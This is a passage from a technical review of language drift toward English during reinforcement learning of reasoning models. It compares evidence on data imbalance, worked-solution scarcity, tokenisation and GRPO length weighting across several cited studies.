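| OlymMATH, easier problems | 73.7% | 67.1% | 3.5% | 14.5% |

The model became somewhat less likely to use the requested language, but more accurate when it did. Accuracy may have risen partly because its answers became much shorter, so fewer hit the length limit, and partly because it complied more often on easier problems. Still, nothing here suggests that practice in English erased its ability to reason in other languages. Wu and colleagues' model also still used other languages when a prefix called for them.

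When a model fails to follow an instruction, that is weaker evidence that it can't do the task than when it fails with a prefix. For example, the Luxembourg model did not follow requests for Chinese that it could easily have met.

*ExpLang* also trained a version that chose its own reasoning language. This model was first fine-tuned on solutions in 13 languages, including English. For the first quarter of reinforcement learning, it received extra reward for using less-used languages, and after that for using languages in which other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. By the end, it had gone back to reasoning mostly in English, but on MATH500 it still used another language 99.9% of the time when asked to.

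This model solved 53.3% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 43.3% for each of two English-only baselines, a lead of only three problems out of 30. On OlymMATH it solved 53%, compared with 44% and 48%. If the gains are real, they suggest that practice in several languages can widen the range of problems a model solves, even when it ends up reasoning in English.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether RLVR narrows that range regardless of language. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model, and that the trained model can no longer solve some problems the base model could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary RLVR can lower pass@k when k is large. Its method adds guidance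 from a teacher model on problems near the limit of the model's ability, and this raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

The Luxembourg experiment suggests that losing languages isn't the main cause of the narrowing, because most of the narrowing on English problems also appeared in the run that preserved the other languages. In *ExpLang*, English-only training raised the share of AIME problems solved at least once from 30.0% to 43.3%, although the shorter answers would also have contributed to that increase.

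### Variety and agreement between languages

When a question has many good answers, a lack of variety is itself a loss. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested how the language of reasoning affects the variety of answers to open-ended questions. They used one prefix to set the reasoning language and another to keep the final answer in English. They sampled 15 answers to each question and used a classifier to group those that were effectively the same.

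On one of two benchmarks, Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English, and an average of 5.4 when it reasoned in a single other language. When it reasoned once in each of 15 languages, it gave 6.6. Languages whose internal representations were further from those of English tended to produce more variety. A language model that graded the answers rated those with non-English reasoning only 1 to 2 points lower on a 100-point scale, so most of the extra variety doesn't seem to be nonsense.

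The effect was much smaller on the other benchmark, where reasoning in another language raised Qwen3-32B's share of distinct answers by just half a point on average. Increasing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, can also make up for reasoning only in English. English reasoning at a temperature of 2.0 was about as varied as mixed-language reasoning at 1.0. The tests did not involve maths, so they don't show that a more varied set of answers would contain more correct solutions.

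Disagreement between languages can also be a sign that something is wrong, since a maths problem should have the same answer in all of them. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, turned this into a training reward that needs no answer key. A model translates 1,000 English GSM8K questions into other languages and answers each version 32 times. With answers in all ten languages pooled, the reward for a final answer y is

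R = log(share of all answers equal to y)

If 240 of 320 answers are "15", each of them gets a reward of log 0.75, or about −0.29. An answer that appears only 16 times gets log 0.05, or about −3.0. GRPO then makes the common answer more likely in every language, whether or not it is right.

Average MGSM accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 44.2% to 59.3% for one with 7 billion, and from 55.2% to 76.9% for one with 14 billion. Part of these gains may come from the models learning to format their answers properly. Wu and colleagues measured 67.2% for the same 7-billion-parameter model before any training, higher than the 59.3% it reached here after training. Prompts or answer checks that worked badly in some languages could explain the low starting score here.

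The comparison with English reasoning is more informative because both models were evaluated on the same test. Elhady and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the 14-billion-parameter model on long English solutions. It mostly reasoned in English before answering in the question's language, and it scored 75.6%. The model trained for agreement scored 76.9% with about a third as many tokens, and the researchers say its reasoning stayed in the question's language. Better accuracy in other languages therefore doesn't always require switching to English.

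English still had a large influence on what the models learned. Rewarding the 7-billion-parameter model only for agreement with its English answers raised accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for rewarding agreement among answers in the same language.

Training a model to give the same answers across languages also reduces the benefit of sampling in several languages. As the success rates in two languages become more alike on each problem, the difference (p_E − p_T) shrinks, and so does the advantage of trying both. This is worthwhile if the model comes to give the same correct answers in both languages, because the user no longer has to choose between conflicting ones.

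### Reasoning that the user can read

A correct answer with reasoning in English may be of limited use to someone who reads only Thai. Qi, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) that users can oversee a model's reasoning only if it is in a language they understand. They translated AIME and GPQA questions into ten languages, added MGSM, and asked six reasoning models to think in specified languages.

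Researchers first gave the model an ordinary instruction to think in the requested language. Then they also started its reasoning for it, with a sentence in that language saying it would think in that language. The model continues from that sentence and usually stays in the language.

| Model and test | Requested language used: instruction | With prefix | Accuracy: instruction | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
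| R1-Distill 7B, AIME | 48.5% | 90.7% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| R1-Distill 32B, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B, GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B, MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

The prefix nearly always worked, but it lowered accuracy on the harder tests. On school arithmetic, the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model lost no accuracy. The losses partly reflect the prefix itself, which pushes the model into text unlike most of what it learned from, as well as how much worse the model reasons in other languages. Training with a language reward avoids that problem, and in the Luxembourg experiment accuracy was about the same as with a correctness-only reward.

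The averages include every pairing of question language and requested language, such as a Telugu question with a request to think in Russian. Most users would want the model to reason in the language of their question. When the two languages matched, results for the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model varied widely. With an instruction alone, it reasoned in Telugu for 97% of Telugu AIME questions and in German for 96% of German ones, but in French for only 3% of French ones. When asked to think in Japanese about Japanese questions, it usually thought in Chinese.

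Instructions can also work in one test and fail in another. The same model thought in Bengali for 98% of Bengali AIME questions. But in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which used general-knowledge questions, every model's compliance with instructions was below 20% in Bengali and Yoruba, though a prefix again raised compliance greatly. A low score with an instruction may therefore reflect the prompt or the test more than the model's ability.

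Qi and colleagues next lightly fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated maths solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The share of reasoning in the requested language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on every test. Using 250 solutions recovered little of the lost accuracy and sometimes reduced the share of reasoning in the requested language. Fine-tuning on the same solutions in English, as in the Luxembourg experiment, would show how much of the loss came from the language.

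The case for readable reasoning also assumes that users trust a model more, or catch more of its mistakes, when they can read its reasoning. Qi and colleagues did not test this, and they did not check whether the models' answers depended on the reasoning they wrote. A user study could compare reasoning written in the user's language with English reasoning translated into that language. Translation would keep the higher accuracy of English reasoning on hard problems, but it could introduce mistakes into the steps the user is trying to check.

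## Data imbalance and tokenisation compared as causes

Researchers usually attribute drift to one of two features of the original model. It was trained on far more English than any other language, and its tokeniser splits English into fewer tokens. Under a correctness-only reward, English spreads if it appears in the rollouts and leads to correct answers more often than other languages do, or if the update gives English answers more weight. Both features are fixed before reinforcement learning starts, so either can cause drift only by affecting one of these conditions.

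The same model can also lose or keep Ukrainian depending on how it is trained. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Llama-3.2-3B ended its Ukrainian training with 0.3% Ukrainian words. In another run, the researchers restricted sampling to the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability, and the model ended with 81.9%. Both runs used the same pre-training text, tokeniser, questions and reward. Adding Korean, Chinese and English questions to training also kept Ukrainian at 79.6%, while adding Korean alone left it at 0.0%.

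### All text or worked solutions

The simplest data explanation is that a model reasons best in the languages most common in its training data, so it should stop using the least common ones first. Some of NAVER's runs fit this. OLMo, a model trained mainly on English, stopped using all five other languages. Llama and the small Qwen model kept at least 92% of their words in Chinese and Japanese, which have much more text online than Thai or Ukrainian. But Llama kept Thai and lost Ukrainian while Qwen did the opposite, although the web has about equal amounts of text in the two languages.

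Published figures are too coarse for a much finer test. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that about 8% of the pre-training tokens were multilingual and about 25% were mathematics and reasoning, but it gives no figure for any single language. For other models, *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) lists only totals: 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages for Qwen2.5, 36 trillion in 119 languages for Qwen3, and 12 trillion in more than 140 languages for Gemma 3.

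A second version of the data-imbalance explanation is that models have seen fewer worked solutions in other languages than in English. A model may have read plenty of Thai news but almost no Thai mathematics. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* that open projects for producing reasoning data overwhelmingly target English and, to a lesser extent, Chinese. If this imbalance causes the drift, training on more English mathematics should widen English's lead in reasoning, and training on a few solutions in another language should narrow it.

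### A trillion extra tokens of mathematics

Barua and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba made by further pre-training Qwen2.5-7B on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. The researchers fine-tuned both models on the same 20,000 English solutions, then asked each one MATH500 questions in nine languages, once with reasoning in English and once in the question's language.

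| Question language | English reasoning: Qwen2.5 | English reasoning: Qwen2.5-Math | Own-language reasoning: Qwen2.5 | Own-language reasoning: Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 89.6% | 91.4% | 76.2% | 39.8% |
| French | 89.6% | 90.6% | 67.2% | 21.2% |
| Thai | 87.0% | 88.6% | 28.6% | 11.6% |
| Swahili | 50.4% | 45.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Average of nine | 80.4% | 81.4% | 32.3% | 12.6% |

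The extra mathematics barely changed English reasoning on this test, but it cut accuracy in the other languages by more than half. On Chinese questions, English reasoning's lead grew from 13 points to 52. Under a correctness-only reward, switching to English would increase the reward of a model like this far more than before.

The explanation from worked solutions doesn't easily account for the Chinese result, because the added text included Chinese. Most of that text may have been English. Alternatively, the maths stage may have left the model's Chinese reasoning intact but made it easier for the English fine-tuning to displace. Fine-tuning both models on Chinese solutions would show which explanation is correct.

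Barua and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 1,000 translated solutions in a single language and compared them with a copy trained on 20,000 English solutions. Training on Telugu solutions raised accuracy on AIME problems in Telugu from 3.3% to 15.3%, while training on French solutions slightly lowered accuracy on the French problems, from 31.0% to 29.0%. Since the Telugu gain came from a tiny addition to 36 trillion pretraining tokens, a shortage of worked Telugu reasoning probably explains part of the model's weakness in Telugu. It doesn't explain all of it, because the English-trained copy solved 34.0% of the Telugu problems when it reasoned in English.

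Son and colleagues trained two copies of each of two models on Korean questions, using the same number of solutions for each copy. Qwen3-32B wrote the reasoning, in English for one copy and in Korean for the other. On competition maths, Gemma-3-4B scored 48.1% with English reasoning and 25.6% with Korean. Kanana-1.5-8B, a model developed in Korea, scored 60.5% with English and 31.8% with Korean. The scores are consistent with a test of 129 questions, which is small but enough to establish gaps of this size.

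Equal amounts of Korean and English reasoning in the last stage of training therefore did not make up for whatever came before. The Korean solutions may also have been worse, since the model that wrote them is probably weaker in Korean. On a test of Korean language and culture, Kanana did about as well with Korean reasoning (67.2%) as with English (66.2%). Its weakness was specific to Korean mathematics, as the worked-solutions explanation predicts. Gemma, however, scored about 10 points lower with Korean reasoning on that test too. A third version, which reasoned mostly in English but kept key Korean terms, did best in five of the six comparisons (two models on three tests). The exception was Kanana on competition maths, where English reasoning scored about three points higher.

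Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Barua and colleagues tested R1-Distill models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME problems. At the largest size, reasoning in the question's language instead of English lowered accuracy by an average of 28.8 points. The largest model did no better in any of the nine languages than the 7-billion-parameter model did in English. Reinforcement learning could therefore still push large models strongly toward English on hard problems. But neither this study nor Son's used reinforcement learning, so they measure only the advantage that could drive drift.

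### Reinforcement learning on a known mix of solutions

To test the data explanation directly, researchers would have to choose the pre-training text, train a model on it, and then apply reinforcement learning. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echo Chamber*, with solution styles instead of languages. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM are short programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 use code in a different format, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary sentences. Each collection has recognisable features, so the researchers could tell which one an answer resembled.

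They then trained the models on GSM8K questions, mostly with PPO, and rewarded only correct answers. The small model trained on all three collections came to use one style almost exclusively during the first pass through the questions, at the same time as its largest rise in accuracy. NAVER's Llama model showed the same coincidence when it switched from Ukrainian to English. The style that became dominant was not always the one that had been most common or most accurate.

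| Model and solutions in pre-training | Most common style before | Most accurate style before | Style that took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters; TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 (62%) | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million parameters; TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion parameters; all three collections | One of the code styles | TinyGSM | Ordinary sentences |

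Doubling the copies of OpenMathInstruct1 reversed the result, although the mix of styles before reinforcement learning was similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. So the amount of pre-training text may matter in ways that can't be seen in a model's answers before reinforcement learning. For example, the model might improve faster in a style it has seen more often. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the paper shows one run for each mix.

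In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary sentences started as the rarest style and were less accurate than TinyGSM, but they still became the dominant style, so accuracy before training was a poor guide to the outcome. If languages behave the same way, a model could drift to English even if English had not worked better at the start. That would help explain cases like Qwen2.5-7B, which stopped using Chinese although Chinese had the higher average accuracy before training.

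Formats are an imperfect substitute for languages. Zhao's questions were all in English and didn't indicate which format to use. A Thai question is a strong cue to answer in Thai, which is why English often starts out rare in the rollouts. TinyGSM answers made up 28% of the small model's output before they became dominant, while many of the multilingual models began with only a few per cent of English. The formats also differ in method, since one is a program and another is a written explanation, whereas a Thai solution and an English one can take the same steps. Zhao and colleagues leave multilingual mixtures as an open question.

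One of their results suggests an easy way to slow drift. When they increased the penalty for moving away from the original model, a model that otherwise switched to TinyGSM still gave some answers in ordinary sentences, and its final accuracy was about the same. The Luxembourg runs had no such penalty. Repeating the correctness-only run with one would show whether it also slows drift toward English.

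### Misread questions and internal English

A model can fail on a Swahili question because it reasons badly in Swahili or because it misunderstands the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, separated these two causes in models that already reason mostly in English. They gave Qwen3-4B the same problems with and without a correct English translation of the question at the start of its reasoning. On PolyMath's easiest level, the translation raised accuracy on Swahili questions from 29.3% to 88.0%, compared with 96.5% on the English versions.

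They also checked whether the model had found the right answer while reasoning but lost it in the final reply. To estimate how much of the gap came from misunderstanding, they used

φ_U = ½ × [(S_U − S_0) + (S_UT − S_T)]

Here S_0 is the ordinary accuracy and S_U is the accuracy with the translation. S_T is the accuracy when the program takes the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply, and S_UT is the accuracy with both changes. For Swahili this gives ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)], or about 58.6 points, which is 87% of the 67.2-point gap between Swahili and English. By the same calculation, misunderstanding accounts for only about 22% of the much smaller German gap.

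Kang's and Barua's studies measure different gaps, which is why this seems to conflict with Barua's finding that reasoning in the question's language is the main weakness. Kang's models reasoned in English throughout, and only the language of the question changed. Kang's result helps explain why a model can switch to English and still do worse on non-English questions, as the small OLMo model did in Korean, but it doesn't explain why the model switches. A model that misreads a Swahili question will usually get it wrong whether it reasons in Swahili or English, so misreading should reduce the advantage of reasoning in English.

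Another proposed cause is that the models already use English internally. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* cites Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), who found that models such as Llama-3.1 process concepts through English-centred representations even when the prompt is in another language. It also cites research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both language-neutral and language-specific circuits, with English often dominating when languages compete. If writing in English requires less conversion from these internal states, English reasoning could be more reliable.

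However, internal representations centred on English cannot be enough to cause drift, because Llama-3.1-8B still wrote more than 90% of its words in Korean and Chinese after NAVER's training. They are also not clearly an alternative to the data explanation, since a model trained mainly on English text could be expected to develop them.

### Longer answers and the length limit

Li and colleagues measured how many tokens Qwen3 needs for the same text in different languages. Chinese takes 1.003 times as many as English, and Russian 1.314 times as many. Their efficiency figures imply a factor of about 1.2 for Spanish, French and Arabic. Higher token counts could favour English in three ways. The first is through the length limit. If a Russian solution takes 31% more tokens, the limit should cut it off more often, and an unfinished answer usually earns no reward.

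This assumes that the model writes equally detailed solutions in every language. The released Qwen3-4B reasoned in Chinese and Russian without further training, but its solutions were not equally detailed in every language.

| Language of problem and reasoning | Tokens for the same text, relative to English | Average tokens per answer | Answers that hit the limit without looping |
|---|---|---|---|
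| English | 1 | 9,568 | 6.7% |
| Chinese | 1.003 | 8,127 | 2.5% |
| Russian | 1.314 | 8,380 | 3.1% |

Russian answers used 12% fewer tokens than English ones, even though Russian needs more tokens for the same text, and they reached the token limit less than half as often. Even among correct, finished answers in the right language, those in Chinese and Russian used about 22–24% fewer tokens than those in English. Reasoning in another language can therefore save tokens, though the problems the model solved in Chinese and Russian may have been slightly easier. The saving also depends on training, since after fine-tuning on translated solutions, a successful Russian answer took about 1.2 times as many tokens as an English one.

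The token limit was also well above the length of an ordinary answer during the Luxembourg reinforcement learning. Late in both phases of the language-reward run, responses averaged just under 2,000 tokens, against limits of 16,384 and 8,192. If the limit favoured English, it more plausibly did so through loops, because a looping answer can reach any limit. The Greek model stayed in Greek under a much tighter limit, which is further evidence against a strong effect from token counts alone.

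### Dividing by the length of the answer

The second possible route is through the update. In the form of GRPO that Wu and colleagues used, the program averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over the group. Each token therefore gets a weight of

A_i / |o_i|

where A_i is the answer's advantage and |o_i| is its length in tokens. Suppose the model solves a problem in 300 tokens of English and 600 tokens of Thai.

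| Answer | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| English, 300 tokens, correct | +1 | +0.0033 |
| Thai, 600 tokens, correct | +1 | +0.0017 |
| English, 300 tokens, wrong | −1 | −0.0033 |
| Thai, 600 tokens, wrong | −1 | −0.0017 |

The weight on the first few tokens matters most for the choice of language, because a model that starts in English usually continues in English. The division makes the update to the English opening twice as strong as the update to the Thai one. This favours English when both answers are correct, since the update encourages both openings, and Thai when both are wrong, since it discourages them.

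If the two languages succeed equally often within a group, these effects cancel out, because each language's advantages sum to zero before the division. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, where English was right three times in four and Thai once in four, the sums were +2 and −2. Dividing by length turns them into +0.0067 for English and −0.0033 for Thai. If the success rates were reversed, the figures would be −0.0067 for English and +0.0033 for Thai. The success rates determine whether training pushes toward or away from each language, and the division makes the push on English stronger relative to the push on Thai.

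This assumes that right and wrong answers in a language are equally long. If wrong Thai answers tend to be longer than right ones, each of their tokens gets an even smaller penalty, which weakens the push away from Thai. For example, a wrong answer that repeats itself for 6,000 tokens has a weight of only −0.00017 per token.

In the Luxembourg experiment, Li and colleagues used PPO and averaged over all the tokens in a batch, so a token's weight did not depend on the length of its answer. The model they rewarded only for correctness still drifted. Division by length may speed up drift in some GRPO runs, but drift doesn't require it. Running GRPO with and without the division on the same Thai questions would show how much it contributes.

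### Finely cut words

The third possibility is that models learn a language less well when the tokeniser splits its words into many small pieces. A given number of training tokens then contains fewer words, and the model has to predict several tokens correctly to write one word. Models should therefore be less accurate in languages that need more tokens per word, which would give English an advantage in the rollouts.

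Barua and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME problems tended to be lower in languages where responses used more tokens. The correlation across languages between accuracy and average response length in tokens was −0.824 for a model fine-tuned on English solutions and −0.915 for models fine-tuned on translated solutions. When the researchers measured length in bytes instead, the correlations shrank to −0.155 and −0.355, so accuracy was much more closely related to token count than to byte count.

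The direction of cause is uncertain, because a failing model often writes longer answers. Failures to produce proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 11.3% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's errors when it reasoned in the question's language and 0.7% when it reasoned in English. Bytes are also an uneven measure of content, since standard text encoding uses three bytes for a Thai letter and one for an unaccented Latin letter.

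Data imbalance is also part of the reason some languages need more tokens than others. Developers usually build a tokeniser by merging sequences of characters that occur often in a sample of text. If the sample contains little Telugu, few Telugu words will become single tokens. Telugu then has both less training text and words split into more tokens, so comparing languages can't show which of the two causes the drift. To separate them, researchers would have to train two models on the same text with different tokenisers, then apply the same reinforcement learning to both.

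Results from the released Qwen3-4B give little support to the idea that token count is the deciding factor. The model reasoned in Russian on Russian problems, although Russian needed the most tokens of the five languages measured, and switched to English on Spanish and French problems, which needed fewer. After correctness-only training, reasoning in Chinese persisted more than in the other four languages. This fits the token explanation because Chinese needs few tokens, but Chinese probably also had the most training text.

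### Why Qwen2.5 left Chinese

Chinese gives the clearest test of whether the number of tokens needed determines the reasoning language, since switching from Chinese to English saves almost no tokens. Li measured this for Qwen3, but Qwen2.5 uses the same tokeniser apart from a few special control tokens, so the figure should apply to Qwen2.5 too.

Wu's 7-billion-parameter model and Huang's 3-billion-parameter model both switched from Chinese to English, although Qwen2.5 should have stayed in Chinese if length decided the outcome. NAVER's 1.5-billion-parameter model did stay in Chinese after training on school arithmetic.

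These models share a tokeniser and probably much of their pre-training text, so neither factor alone can explain the different results. Huang's questions were more varied and harder than NAVER's, and NAVER's Qwen model also switched from Korean to English on harder problems. Both results would make sense if English had an advantage mainly on difficult mathematics, which could come from a shortage of worked solutions in Chinese. The models also differed in size and earlier fine-tuning, so training one of them on both sets of Chinese questions would be a better test.

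### The proposed causes and the evidence

| Proposed cause | Consistent with | Contradicted by | Tested directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less text in the language | OLMo losing all five languages; Llama and the smallest Qwen2.5 model keeping Chinese and Japanese | Llama and Qwen losing different languages out of Thai and Ukrainian, if web text is a fair guide | For solution styles, not languages (Zhao and colleagues) |
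| Fewer worked solutions in the language | A larger lead for English after extra maths training; gains from 1,000 Telugu solutions | Possibly the fall in Chinese reasoning after training that included Chinese maths | For accuracy, not drift (Barua and colleagues) |
| Misread questions | Low scores on Swahili questions even with English reasoning | No result, but it doesn't predict a switch to English | For accuracy, not drift (Kang and colleagues) |
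| English-centred internal representations | Drift in many models towards English | Llama-3.1-8B keeping Korean and Chinese, if this is meant as a sufficient cause | No |
| Answers reaching the length limit | Drift in a Luxembourg model that often looped outside English | Russian answers hitting the limit less often than English ones; the stable Greek model | No |
| GRPO's division by length | Drift in GRPO runs where English succeeds more often | Drift under PPO without the division, if this is meant as a necessary cause | Only by its absence (Li and colleagues) |
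| Finely cut words | Lower accuracy in languages whose answers take more tokens | Qwen2.5 leaving Chinese; Qwen3-4B keeping Russian but not Spanish or French | No |
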